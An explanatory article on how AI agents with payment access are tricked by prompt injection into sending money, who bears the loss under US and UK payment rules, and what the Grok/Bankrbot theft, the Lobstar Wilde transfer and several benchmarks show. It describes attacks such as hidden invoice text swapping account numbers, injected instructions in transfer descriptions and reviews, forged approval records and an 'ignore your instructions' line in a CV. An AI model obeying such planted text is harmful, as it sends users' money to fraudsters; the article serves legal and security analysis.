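# Who pays, and what can be reversed, when an AI agent is tricked into sending money

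## What does it mean to trick an AI agent into paying?

An AI agent is software built on a large language model that chooses and carries out actions for a user, whereas an ordinary chatbot only replies. Some agents now buy goods in online shops, pay bills and invoices from a bank account, and send cryptocurrency. To do this, an agent has to read things its user did not write, such as emails, product pages and invoices, and whoever controls some of that text may be able to steer the payment. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British think tank RUSI, points out that a fraudster then has to fool only the software. The user may never see the deceptive text.

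When such a payment goes through, the main questions are who bears the loss and whether the payment can be reversed. Payment law has long had rules for stolen cards, and some countries have newer rules for people tricked into sending money. A deceived AI agent falls somewhere between these cases. In *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues name the user, the AI developer, the company offering the agent and the merchant as candidates for the loss, and find no clear answer in US law. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) asks the public whether British rules on consent and liability need updating for agents.

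### From instruction to payment

People in the industry do not agree on what counts as an agent. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarises a June 2026 meeting of payments specialists, where the word covered everything from software told "if I board a train, pay for it" to software told "find me the best price". A broader instruction leaves more decisions to the agent, and so gives an outsider more to influence.

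The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade body for US retail banks, excludes ordinary autopay from the definition. Autopay follows a fixed rule, such as paying the electric bill on the 15th. An agent gets a goal, such as finding a good laptop for a teenager under $500, and works out how to meet it.

An agent makes a payment in roughly five steps. The user gives an instruction, perhaps with limits on price or payee. The agent gathers material by searching the web, opening pages or reading the inbox. Its language model reads the instruction and the material together and chooses a payee and an amount. The agent then presents a payment credential, which is whatever the payment system accepts as proof that the order comes from the payer's side: stored card details, access to a bank account, or the private key that signs transfers on a blockchain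 (a shared ledger that many computers keep, with no bank in charge). The payment system, meaning the card network, bank transfer scheme or blockchain and its rules, then transfers the money.

Products differ in whether a person checks the payment before the credential is entered. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) surveys systems ranging from agents that only read and analyse, to agents that draft a transaction, to agents that sign on their own. When nobody checks, the user has consented in advance to any payment that meets the terms. The bankers' white paper treats this advance consent as the real difference from older electronic payments. A confirmation screen only partly solves the problem, because a person who sees the right name, the right amount and an unfamiliar string of digits will probably tap "yes".

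### Prompt injection

The best-known way to trick an agent is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. David C gives an example from recruitment in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. An employer's software uses a language model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him. This can work because the model receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next, without reliably separating the employer's instructions from the contents of the CV. Programmers can fix a similar weakness in databases by keeping commands and data apart, but David C doubts that the same fix is possible for language models.

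He prefers to think of the model as a confusable deputy, a program that someone with fewer powers can induce to use its own. That describes a payment well, because the attacker can reach the user's account only through the agent.

An attack can rely on persuasion rather than anything that looks like a command. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) includes a set of attacks that could not address the AI, fake the user's consent or impersonate anyone. Instead, they used claims such as that doing nothing would harm the user, or that sending something would merely complete the task. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would find little in these attacks.

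An attacker can replace a payment entirely or change just one detail of it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of each. In the first, the user wants a refund moved to savings, and planted text makes the agent pay a bill instead. In the second, the user wants to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and a planted "correction" inflates the total, so the agent uses the right function and pays the right person but sends too much. I expect the second kind to be harder to notice afterwards, because the rest of the payment is what the user asked for.

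The text can arrive in a bank transfer or on a web page. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, got instructions into a bank's assistant by sending a customer two cents with the instructions in the transfer's description field. The result was a phishing message, not a payment. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

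### Two cases

Two invented cases make it possible to compare payment systems on the same facts.

In Case A, a householder tells an agent with access to her bank account to pay a contractor's invoice of 2,000 (dollars in the United States, pounds in Britain). The work is done and the invoice is genuine. While looking for the payment details, the agent reads a message from a fraudster. Text in the message that a human reader would not see gives a different account for the contractor, and the agent sends the 2,000 there by bank transfer. The householder finds out when the contractor asks where the money is. In a variant, the agent pays in a stablecoin, a blockchain token meant to match the value of a currency.

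In Case B, a user tells an agent to buy a certain appliance for $400. A fraudulent shop has written its page to attract shopping agents and steer them into choosing it. The agent picks that shop and pays with the user's stored card. The charge goes through because the shop can take cards like any other merchant, but the appliance never arrives.

Both cases are plausible. For Case A, *A2AS* (2025) describes hidden text in an invoice that makes an assistant replace the vendor's account number with the attacker's. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, reports fake invoices from October 2026 that contained invisible text for email agents. For Case B, Visa's *Agentic Commerce* warns of counterfeit shops built to deceive shopping agents. The evidence on how easily agents fall for these shops is mixed. For *Scamlexity*, the security firm Guardio sent an AI browser to a fake Walmart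 store to buy a watch. According to Dataconomy, the browser completed the purchase in some runs and stopped in others. iTnews reports in *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* that it could not get the same browser to check out at all.

### Who might bear the loss

The thief ought to pay, but victims often cannot find the thief or the money. That leaves the parties in this table to bear the loss. The bankers' white paper also lists data aggregators, payment processors and wallet companies.

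| Party | Case A: the invoice | Case B: the appliance |
|---|---|---|
| User | Asked the agent to pay a real debt | Asked the agent to buy a real product |
| Agent provider | Supplies the agent to the user and sets what it can do unasked | Same |
| Model developer | Built the language model inside the agent; may or may not be the agent provider | Same |
| Merchant or payee | The contractor, honest and still without the money | The fraudulent shop |
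| Sending bank | Holds the user's account and sends the transfer | Issued the user's card |
| Receiving bank | Holds the fraudster's account | Collects card payments for the shop |
| Token issuer | Issues the stablecoin, in the variant only | Not involved |

Most of the parties to a disputed payment can defend what they did. The law firm FBT Gibbons imagines a dispute over a purchase from an honest merchant. The user never approved the purchase, the merchant filled a valid order, the payment company received a valid credential, and the agent's platform can show that the purchase fitted the user's settings. All of this may be true at once, and each party holds only part of the record. The bankers expect customers to call their bank first, whoever was at fault.

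### Four events that look alike on a statement

A payment the user disputes may have one of four quite different histories.

In credential theft, a thief gets the password, card number or key and makes the payment himself, without involving the user's agent. Most people's intuitions about refunds come from this familiar kind of fraud.

In a manipulated payment, the thief deceives or steers the agent into using the credential, but never holds it. Cases A and B are both manipulated payments.

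An agent can also make a payment mistake without being tricked. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* describes an agent that misreads an update and pays a genuine invoice twice. In the bankers' example, a request for five apples becomes five pounds of apples. Participants at the Clifford Chance meeting worried about an agent with a £200 limit that finds the product for £202. None of these cases involves a fraudster, and usually an honest payee has the money.

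A user may also regret a purchase that the agent made as asked, and some users may lie about what happened. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *The art of assessing customer intent* describes customers who send money to an accomplice and then tell the bank that a scammer took it. A user could just as easily claim that an agent was tricked, so any rule that refunds manipulated payments needs some way to check the claim.

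The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that planted reviews and doctored listings can mislead an agent told to find the lowest price, even without a hidden command. At some point, this becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing. A single fraud can also cause two kinds of loss. Visa warns that a fake shop may keep the card details and use them again. In Case B, the $400 would still be a manipulated payment, but any later charge would count as use of stolen credentials.

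### Authorized, final, reversed, reimbursed

A payment is authorized when the law treats the payer as having agreed to it, and unauthorized otherwise. This legal conclusion can differ from what the user wanted and from what the bank's computers accepted. The test also depends on the type of payment. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (Goodwin, 2026) explains that US credit card law counts apparent authority, which is roughly the appearance of permission. The US rule for electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts depends on actual authority.

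In a push payment, the payer's side sends the money, as with the bank transfer in Case A. In Case B, the payee's side collects the money through the card network. This difference matters because some refund schemes cover only authorized push payment fraud, in which a scammer deceives the payer into sending the money.

Finality is the point after which a payment system will not reverse a payment. The bankers' white paper rates card payments as reversible, payments over ACH (the US network for batches of bank transfers) as reversible within limits, and stablecoin payments as not reversible. Algithami says that blockchains in general have no undo button.

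Reversal, which returns the money that was sent, is often confused with reimbursement, which compensates the victim with someone else's money whether or not anyone recovers the payment. Under the British scheme for push payment fraud, the sending and receiving firms split the cost of reimbursement equally, up to a cap of £85,000 (Freshfields, 2026). Card payments can involve both. The card issuer generally reimburses the cardholder for an unauthorized charge and may then recover the sum from the merchant's bank through a chargeback, the card networks' procedure for taking back a disputed payment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

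Even if nobody can reverse a payment, the user does not have to bear the loss. And reversing a payment after an honest merchant has shipped the goods only moves the loss to the merchant.

### Why a manipulated payment fits badly

An industry group led by the Federal Reserve devised the FraudClassifier, a scheme for sorting payment fraud. It has no legal force, but it illustrates the difficulty. According to FedPayments Improvement's *FAQs for the FraudClassifier Model*, the first step is to determine whether an authorized or unauthorized party initiated the payment.

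Case A partly fits the labels given to two worked examples in FedPayments Improvement's *Better Fraud Data. Better Defense*. The closest match seems to be Paul, who receives a fake invoice for roof repairs and mails a check. His case is labeled "authorized party was manipulated". But Paul read the invoice and believed it, whereas the householder in Case A never saw the message, so she believed nothing false about where her money was going. In another example, a roommate logs in with a stolen password and redirects a bill payment that the account holder had set up. In Case A, an outsider also redirected a payment the householder had ordered, but nobody stole a password or logged in.

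Better proof of the user's instructions does not fully solve the problem. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested a shopping agent on a Google protocol that uses mandates, which are signed records of what the user has approved. Instructions planted in a product description put the attacker's product first in all ten trials, and the signatures remained valid. The test was small and used an older model and one shopping request, so the success rate is weak evidence about current agents. Even so, a signature showing that nobody altered the order after signing does not rule out manipulation before signing, which is what happened here.

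That leaves a payment that nobody on the user's side wanted, made with a genuine credential and under a real delegation. Ashfords focuses on whether the agent stayed within the substance of its authority, and the two cases differ on this. The householder in Case A named her payee, and the agent paid someone else. She arguably never delegated that, although a bank might answer that she let the agent look up the account details and it did. The user in Case B left the choice of shop to the agent, which chose one, paid the agreed price for the right appliance, and broke no instruction.

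## How often are paying agents tricked, and what has it cost?

There is no published estimate of the share of agent payments that outsiders have steered, or of the total lost that way. The evidence consists of a few incidents that people happened to notice and a larger number of tests in which researchers attacked agents. The two best-known incidents of 2026 involved cryptocurrency, so neither is much like a case involving a contractor's invoice or a missing appliance.

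### The Grok and Bankrbot theft

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people publicly on the social network X. A separate company, Bankr, runs a bot called Bankrbot that moves cryptocurrency when someone asks it to in an ordinary post. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and Grok's account had one.

Bankless reports that a user had already taken money from that wallet in March 2025, by persuading Grok to hand over about 4 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) in trading fees from a token called DRB. Bankr announced that its bot would stop answering Grok, but left out this restriction when it later rewrote the bot.

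CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft of May 4, 2026. The attacker first identified a membership token in Grok's wallet that widened the range of transfers Bankr allowed the wallet to make. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, he had sent the token there himself. He then posted an encoded message on X, which Grok translated in a public reply. The translation was a payment instruction addressed to Bankrbot, which treated the reply as a command from the wallet's controller and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB. The original post has since disappeared, so this account of it relies on other people's descriptions.

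Nobody stole a password or a key, and Grok had only translated a message. Bankrbot, which could spend money, treated Grok's public output as a command because it came from the account that controlled the wallet.

The victim is also hard to identify. BeInCrypto reports Bankr as saying that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Bankr holds no keys to it. The victim is easier to identify in Case A, where a householder wanted a payment made.

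Estimates of the loss run from $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto reports two figures, about $150,000 and about $174,000, while CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000. These are market values for a thinly traded token, so the attacker, who sold quickly, may well have received less.

Accounts of the recovery differ more seriously. Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that 80% of the funds had come back and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. Some reports describe the missing part as an informal "bug bounty", a reward for finding a flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, calls the whole incident theft and says the attacker offered to return the 80% only after people had identified him. According to an article on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC, all the funds returned to Grok's wallet, converted into ETH and the dollar stablecoin USDC.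 "All" may mean all that the attacker sent back, but the article doesn't make this clear.

The money came back because the thief returned it, apparently under pressure. In every account, the blockchain transfer itself was never reversed. A householder who lost 2,000 in the stablecoin variant of Case A probably couldn't rely on a crowd of strangers to track down the recipient.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

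The other incident was closer to an accident. On February 20, 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers launched a token named after the agent and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. A user on X then wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent tried to send about $300 worth of tokens, in line with its earlier gifts, but sent all of its roughly 53 million tokens.

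Pash later explained publicly that the agent's session had crashed. After the restart, the agent still had its notes on disk but had lost the conversation, which included the fact that it already held a large stock of the token. It bought a few tokens for the gift, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent everything.

The stranger's story persuaded the agent to send him money, but it would have sent only about $300 without a bookkeeping error. The blockchain software company Edge & Node notes that the published post-mortem ruled out deliberate prompt injection. Most of this loss should therefore be classed as a payment error, like paying an invoice twice, even though the money went to a stranger with a doubtful story.

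Reports differ on how much the tokens were worth. ForkLog values them at about $250,000. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* gives the same figure and adds that they later rose to more than $420,000. SolanaFloor values them at $441,000 when the agent sent them and almost $550,000 afterwards. The $250,000 and $441,000 figures cannot both be right for the moment of transfer. The reporters probably used prices from different hours, when the token was very new and volatile.

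The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and got only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The attention brought in trading fees, and by the end of the weekend the agent's wallet had reportedly grown to more than $300,000.

The total cost of the two incidents depends heavily on what is counted. Their headline values add up to between $400,000 and $641,000. The total is about $70,000 to $80,000 if it includes only the $40,000 sale and the fifth of Grok's tokens that Bankr describes as outstanding.

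Lobstar Wilde lost its memory by accident, but an attacker can also tamper with an agent's memory. Patlan and Sheng (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, studied such attacks on cryptocurrency agents a year earlier. They built a benchmark of more than 150 tasks, including transfers and trades, with more than 500 attack cases. Defensive instructions in the prompt were not enough to protect an agent once an attacker had corrupted its memory.

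### Tests on shopping agents

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing Case B. The researchers had two browser agents shop in a working imitation of an online store, running each agent on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They planted instructions only where an ordinary reviewer or seller could write, such as in product reviews. Across the four combinations of agent and model, the planted instructions worked in 42% to 69% of runs.

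That range includes leaked addresses and cancelled orders as well as purchases, but a narrower experiment in the study tested only whether the agent would buy the attacker's product. When the product belonged to the category the user had asked for, the attack succeeded 71% of the time on one browser agent and 79% on the other. With a product from a different category, success fell to about 30%. An agent is apparently easiest to steer towards something close to what its user wanted, which is what the fraudulent appliance shop offers.

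Some attacks failed because the agent got stuck before it reached the planted text. When Wang and colleagues started one agent at that text, the attacks' success rate rose from 71% to 97%. An agent that navigates better could therefore be easier to exploit, unless it also gets better at resisting attacks.

Agents can also miss deceptions that contain no instructions. One example is *price drift*, in which the price changes on the way to checkout. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) reports violation rates on this test of 89% for GPT-5.1 and 90% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, even with a prompt meant to reduce the problem.

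All of these models date from 2025, so the numbers don't measure how the best agents now on sale perform.

### Tests on agents that hold money

Newer models vary widely in how often they are tricked. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 of them 80 payment tasks each, with simulated sellers but real payments in USDC. The sellers used ordinary dishonesty, such as quoting more than the list price or asking for payment twice. Nine of the 12 models were tricked at least once. When asked to pay again for data they had already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108 encounters.

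GPT-6 Astra, however, was not tricked in any of its 127 encounters with a trap. GPT-6 Luna, from the same company, passed only two of the 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it met, while its Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. The sums were tiny, often a tenth of a cent, and each model attempted each task once. Even so, an agent provider that picks a cheaper model may be putting its users' money at much greater risk, and the users may never learn which model they have.

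The largest payment test used attacks from a contest held between March and August 2026, in which people competed for prizes by trying to talk a simulated bank's agent into sending money against its rules. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, replayed their 4,371 attacks on 14 models. Uchibeke's company develops a check that sits between an agent and its payment tool, but the results here are for the models alone. At the three levels where the agent could pay only approved recipients, it paid someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs, or 0.18%, and five models never did. Most of the 140 payments came from one trick, a forged record showing that a check had already approved the payee.

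At one of those levels, the agent asked to make a payment in 79% of runs. These requests can't all be counted as thefts, because the rules allowed documented payments to one recipient, and nearly all the requests named him. Only 25 of 34,972 runs at that level sent money to anyone else. Uchibeke also warns that a payment to an approved recipient may still be based on a false story.

Case A has more in common with the contest's easiest level, where the agent could pay anyone. There the share of runs with a payment request averaged 11%, and Uchibeke reports a range across models from zero to 42%. The attacks differed from level to level, so the list of approved recipients may not fully explain the lower figures elsewhere. The contestants also spoke to the agent directly, whereas the fraudster in Case A depends on the agent reading his message. His approach may be harder, since two Claude models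 ignored a spoofed invoice in a small wallet test in *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026).

### Will agents always be open to injection?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest with about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through planted text. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper treats these rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single exchange, because contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger.

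Attackers' success rates can change quickly from one Anthropic model to the next. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked a browser agent running Opus 4.8 31% of the time before additional safeguards engaged. For its successor, Opus 5, The Decoder reports a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic also says that resistance to prompt injection improved the most in its agent-safety tests. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true rate of about 2% could produce the same result. In a separate test that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2% of the time.

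*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* gives a reason to doubt that the rate at which agents are tricked can ever reach zero. An agent often has to act on claims made by outsiders, and some of those claims are true. Suppose the message in Case A had said that the contractor had changed banks, as contractors sometimes do. An agent that ignores every such message will sometimes send money to a closed account, but one that believes some of them will also believe a fraudster who writes the same thing. Without other evidence, no fixed rule can block every attack and still let every honest request through.

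The paper calls this an informal argument and supports it with experiments on email assistants. Two commercial-style filters did about as well as chance at spotting messages that falsely claimed the user's authority. An automated attacker that kept adjusting its story succeeded 96.7% of the time against an assistant that had resisted more than 99% of fixed attacks.

I think the phrase "without other evidence" matters because a payer can often get other evidence, for example by calling the contractor on a number from an old invoice. The argument also implies only that some attack will work, so the rate of loss could still be very low.

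In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built websites that gave coding agents five pieces of genuine help and then asked for a harmful step, such as leaking data or deleting files. On average, the attack worked in 71% of 56 workplace scenarios, with up to two tries at each. Adding a check that stopped web content from authorizing sensitive actions cut the rate to zero, and the agents still completed every task.

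That result doesn't refute the "always" argument, because Xu and colleagues designed every scenario so that the agent could finish without the harmful step. Their check never had to block a request that the task depended on. In Case A, by contrast, the agent has to get an account number from somewhere to finish the task.

### From test results to losses

The expected loss on a payment is the chance that it meets an attack, times the chance that the attack works, times the amount that nobody recovers. The injection tests estimate the chance that an attack works. They provide almost no information about how often payments meet attacks, because the researchers supply the attack, and little about how much money is never recovered, because a bank might stop the transfer or a stablecoin issuer might freeze the tokens.

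Total losses depend heavily on the missing first term. At 0.5%, the lowest rate in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, a fraudster who got a message in front of 100,000 invoice-paying agents would collect 500 payments. If each payment were 2,000, he would collect a million in all. If the message reached only ten agents, he would probably collect nothing. Losses might also come in bursts, since text that fools one copy of a model will probably fool many others.

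Published attack success rates range from zero in the Opus 5 browser scenarios to ten out of ten in a small test of Google's payment protocol by Debi and colleagues. Averaging them would be meaningless because the tests used different models, attacks and definitions of success.

Incident records cannot show how often paying agents are tricked or what it has cost. Both of the famous cases happened on public blockchains and in public posts, where anyone could see them. Someone who loses money from a bank account reports it to the bank, which may not know that an agent was involved. Known cases therefore cluster in cryptocurrency partly because they are easier to see there, and partly because its users freely give software control of their wallets.

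The existing records are thin. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Grok theft, *Incident 1556*, rests on two press reports. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* is an AI-generated summary that gives two different ranges for the same loss. The OECD's entry on Lobstar Wilde, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, attributes the transfer to a misreading of the stranger's request, whereas Pash says the agent misread its own balance. Anyone who used only these entries to sort losses into fraud and error could easily get the split wrong.

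A lack of reported cases doesn't prove much either. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a live marketplace where agents can hire people and found no agents compromised by prompt injection, but a job posted by a compromised agent might look like any other. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) says that defenders currently have no way to measure automated attacks on payment systems.

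## Who bears the loss on a US bank transfer or debit payment?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, cover most US consumer bank transfers and debit card payments. The bank bears nearly all of the loss if a transfer is unauthorized, while the customer usually bears all of it if the transfer is authorized. The official examples involve stolen cards and relatives who go beyond what the account holder allowed, and it is unclear whether a payment counts as authorized when a fraudster has tricked the customer's AI agent into making it.

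The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation E and explains it in an official commentary and in a less formal set of answers, *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. The regulation covers debit card payments, ACH transfers and person-to-person app payments. It applies only to accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it doesn't cover a firm's account.

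### The definition of an unauthorized transfer

A transfer is unauthorized when someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The consumer in Case A clearly got no benefit, because the $2,000 went to a fraudster and the contractor is still unpaid.

The definition still excludes fraud by the consumer or an accomplice, transfers by the bank or its employees, and transfers by a person to whom the consumer furnished an "access device". The CFPB defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access that the consumer can use to initiate transfers, and a banking password seems to fit. The access-device exclusion ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers, so anyone who suspects an agent has good reason to call the bank at once.

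Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer owes nothing for a bank employee's erroneous or fraudulent transfers, despite the exclusion for bank employees. A bank that supplies its own AI agent might have to bear the losses from that agent's mistakes on similar grounds, although the comment mentions only employees.

Secondary accounts of these exclusions need checking. The Consumer Bankers Association white paper lists a benefit to the consumer as one of the facts that restore her protection after she gives someone her access device. This is backwards, because a transfer that benefits her does not count as unauthorized.

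### Liability limits and reporting deadlines

A consumer may still bear a small part of an unauthorized transfer. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits her share to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen access device within two business days of learning of the loss. If she reports later, she owes up to $50 for what the thief took during those two days, plus any later transfers that the bank proves a prompt report would have stopped, up to $500 in total.

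The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives an example in which a thief steals a card on Monday, and the owner learns of it that day but doesn't report it until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the owner owes $500, with $50 from Tuesday and $450 from Thursday. If the thief instead takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the owner owes $150.

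The consumer has a separate deadline to report an unauthorized transfer, 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it. If she misses it, she can be liable without limit for transfers made after the 60 days and before her report, if the bank proves that an earlier report would have prevented them. When no access device was involved, she is not liable for transfers made before this deadline.

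The bankers' white paper says that liability is "uncapped" if the consumer does not report within 60 days. This could mislead someone with a single old loss, because the lower limits still apply to transfers made before the deadline passed. If the transfer in Case A is unauthorized, the householder should owe no more than $50 even if she reports it late, because there was no later transfer that her report could have stopped.

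A second payment could change that if the agent saves the fraudster's account number as the contractor's and sends another $2,000 there 70 days after the bank mailed the statement showing the first transfer. A householder who had reported nothing by then could bear all of the second payment and up to $50 of the first, for a total of up to $2,050.

Under the commentary, a consumer's carelessness does not raise her liability, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. By the same reasoning, a bank could not use her choice of an easily fooled agent as grounds to charge her more than $50 of an unauthorized transfer.

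### Disputing a transfer

The householder has 60 days from the statement to tell the bank what she thinks went wrong. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, the bank then has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days if it first credits her account with the disputed sum. It may hold back $50 of that credit if it reasonably believes the transfer was unauthorized. For debit card purchases and some other transfers, the limit is 90 days instead of 45.

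She can spend the provisional credit in the meantime, but if the bank concludes that the transfer was authorized, it can take the money back after explaining its findings in writing. It must also give her copies of the documents it relied on if she asks.

Those documents may contain little information about the agent. A bank that has no agreement with the other party to the transfer only has to review its own records. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* adds that the bank can't look only at the payment order if its other records, such as those showing the account's usual payees, could help. But the fraudster's message is in the householder's inbox, and the agent provider probably holds the log showing how the agent used that message.

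If the dispute reaches court, *§ 1693g. Consumer liability* (GovInfo) requires the bank to prove either that the transfer was authorized or that the conditions for charging the consumer part of the loss are met. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, expects consumers to have trouble showing that they received no benefit from an agent's purchase. That is hard to reconcile with the statute, which does not require the consumer to prove that a transfer was unauthorized.

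The burden of proof matters less if the bank can easily meet it. A login record and the householder's own account would probably prove that she gave her credentials to the agent provider. The legal effect of that fact remains in dispute.

### Giving a credential to a friend, or losing it to a thief

Under the commentary, if a consumer gives someone such as a relative or co-worker an access device and authority to make transfers, and that person exceeds the authority, the consumer is fully liable until she tells the bank to stop honoring that person's transfers. For example, if her brother borrows her debit card to withdraw $100 and takes $600, she is liable for the full $600 rather than $50.

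By contrast, a transfer is unauthorized if the person who initiates it obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. In 2021 guidance, the CFPB applied this rule to a caller who pretends to be from the bank and talks a customer into revealing a login code. A customer who is tricked this way has not "furnished" the code in the legal sense. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) pointed out that the commentary's answer here conflicts with the access-device exclusion.

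The CFPB also treats a transfer as unauthorized when a fraudster steals account details that the consumer willingly gave to an honest third party. In one of its examples, a fraudster hacks the computers of a merchant, lender or employer and uses a consumer's details to send himself money. In another, a fraudster hacks a consumer's phone and pays himself from its mobile wallet, which is also an unauthorized transfer.

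A manipulated payment partly resembles each of these cases. The householder trusted the agent provider with her credential, as she might trust a brother, and an outsider then tricked the agent into using it against her. But the outsider never obtained the credential, so the fraud comment does not literally apply.

### Did the agent provider exceed its authority?

Under the interpretation most favorable to banks, the householder gave an access device to someone who then went beyond her instructions, so she bears the full $2,000 loss.

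The Federal Reserve's parallel version of the rule, which Lexaris reproduces, defines a "person" as a human being or an organization. That excludes the agent, which is software, but includes the company that runs it. If the householder's credential is stored on the provider's servers and those servers submit the payment, a bank can plausibly say that the provider initiated the transfer. The exclusion has no exception for a trusted person who acts by mistake or because somebody lied to them.

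The argument is weaker for an agent that runs on the householder's own computer, because her password may never have reached any company. The software's developer does not hold an access device, just as the maker of her web browser does not.

The type of credential might matter too. Some agents may connect through a digital token that the bank issues for the agent alone. The consumer can't use that token herself, so it arguably falls outside the regulation's definition of an access device. A bank could answer that she uses it through the agent. It could also cite the statute's exclusion, which in the version on Justia covers any "card, code, or other means of access" that the consumer furnished.

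Regulation E can also apply to an agent provider. The CFPB treats a company as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic transfers, as some payment apps do. A provider with its own wallet product could therefore have to investigate the householder's complaint alongside her bank. She would still need to show that the transfer fits one of the rule's categories of error.

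### Did the fraudster make the transfer through the agent?

The householder's best argument is that the fraudster initiated the transfer, using the agent as his tool. He is a person other than the consumer, he had no authority, and she received no benefit. She never gave him anything, so the access-device exclusion doesn't cover him. If this argument succeeded, the bank would bear at least $1,950.

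The CFPB's hacking examples help her because they establish that a consumer who gives a company a credential is not responsible for every later use of it. The phone example is especially close to her case, since the fraudster pays himself through software that already holds the credential and may never learn the card number.

The main difficulty is the word "initiated", which Regulation E does not define. If the householder had read a fake invoice herself and sent the money, she would have initiated the transfer, and it would not be unauthorized. Her being deceived would not turn the fraudster into the initiator. A bank can reasonably ask why deceiving her software should have a different effect. (Whether banks should refund people who are tricked into sending money through services such as Zelle is a separate dispute.)

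The commentary, however, treats a withdrawal as unauthorized if a robber forces the consumer to make it at an ATM, even though she pressed the buttons. This comment covers force at an ATM, not lies. It helps the householder only by showing that who physically gives the order does not always determine whether a transfer is authorized.

Much therefore depends on whether prompt injection is more like hacking a company's computer or lying to its staff, and the answer could differ from one message to another. Hidden text that overrides the agent's instructions resembles hacking, while a false but ordinary claim that the contractor has changed banks resembles lying, since a human assistant might have believed it too. It would be odd if the householder's refund depended on how the fraudster worded his message, especially since she probably never saw it.

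### Did the user make the transfer herself?

A bank could also argue that the householder initiated the transfer herself, with no other person involved. She used software to pay a bill, as she might use a browser or a banking app, and the software entered the wrong account number. If that is right, the transfer cannot be unauthorized and she bears the $2,000 loss.

This reading works best when the agent runs on the householder's own machine, where the exceeded-authority argument is weakest. It also fits the definition of a person, since it does not have to treat software as one. Its weakness is that a browser sends the order its user typed, whereas here the householder ordered a payment to her contractor and the agent chose a different account because an outsider supplied it. If her general instruction covers that choice, it is hard to see why it would not cover any payment the agent might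 make.

She could instead argue that the transfer was "incorrect" because the money went to the wrong place. This is a separate category of error that does not depend on who authorized the payment. The bank would reply that it carried out the order it received, and the Act gives that answer some support. It makes banks liable for failing to send the correct amount on time when the consumer has "properly instructed" them, which suggests that a transfer is correct if it matches the order.

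### What banks can change by contract

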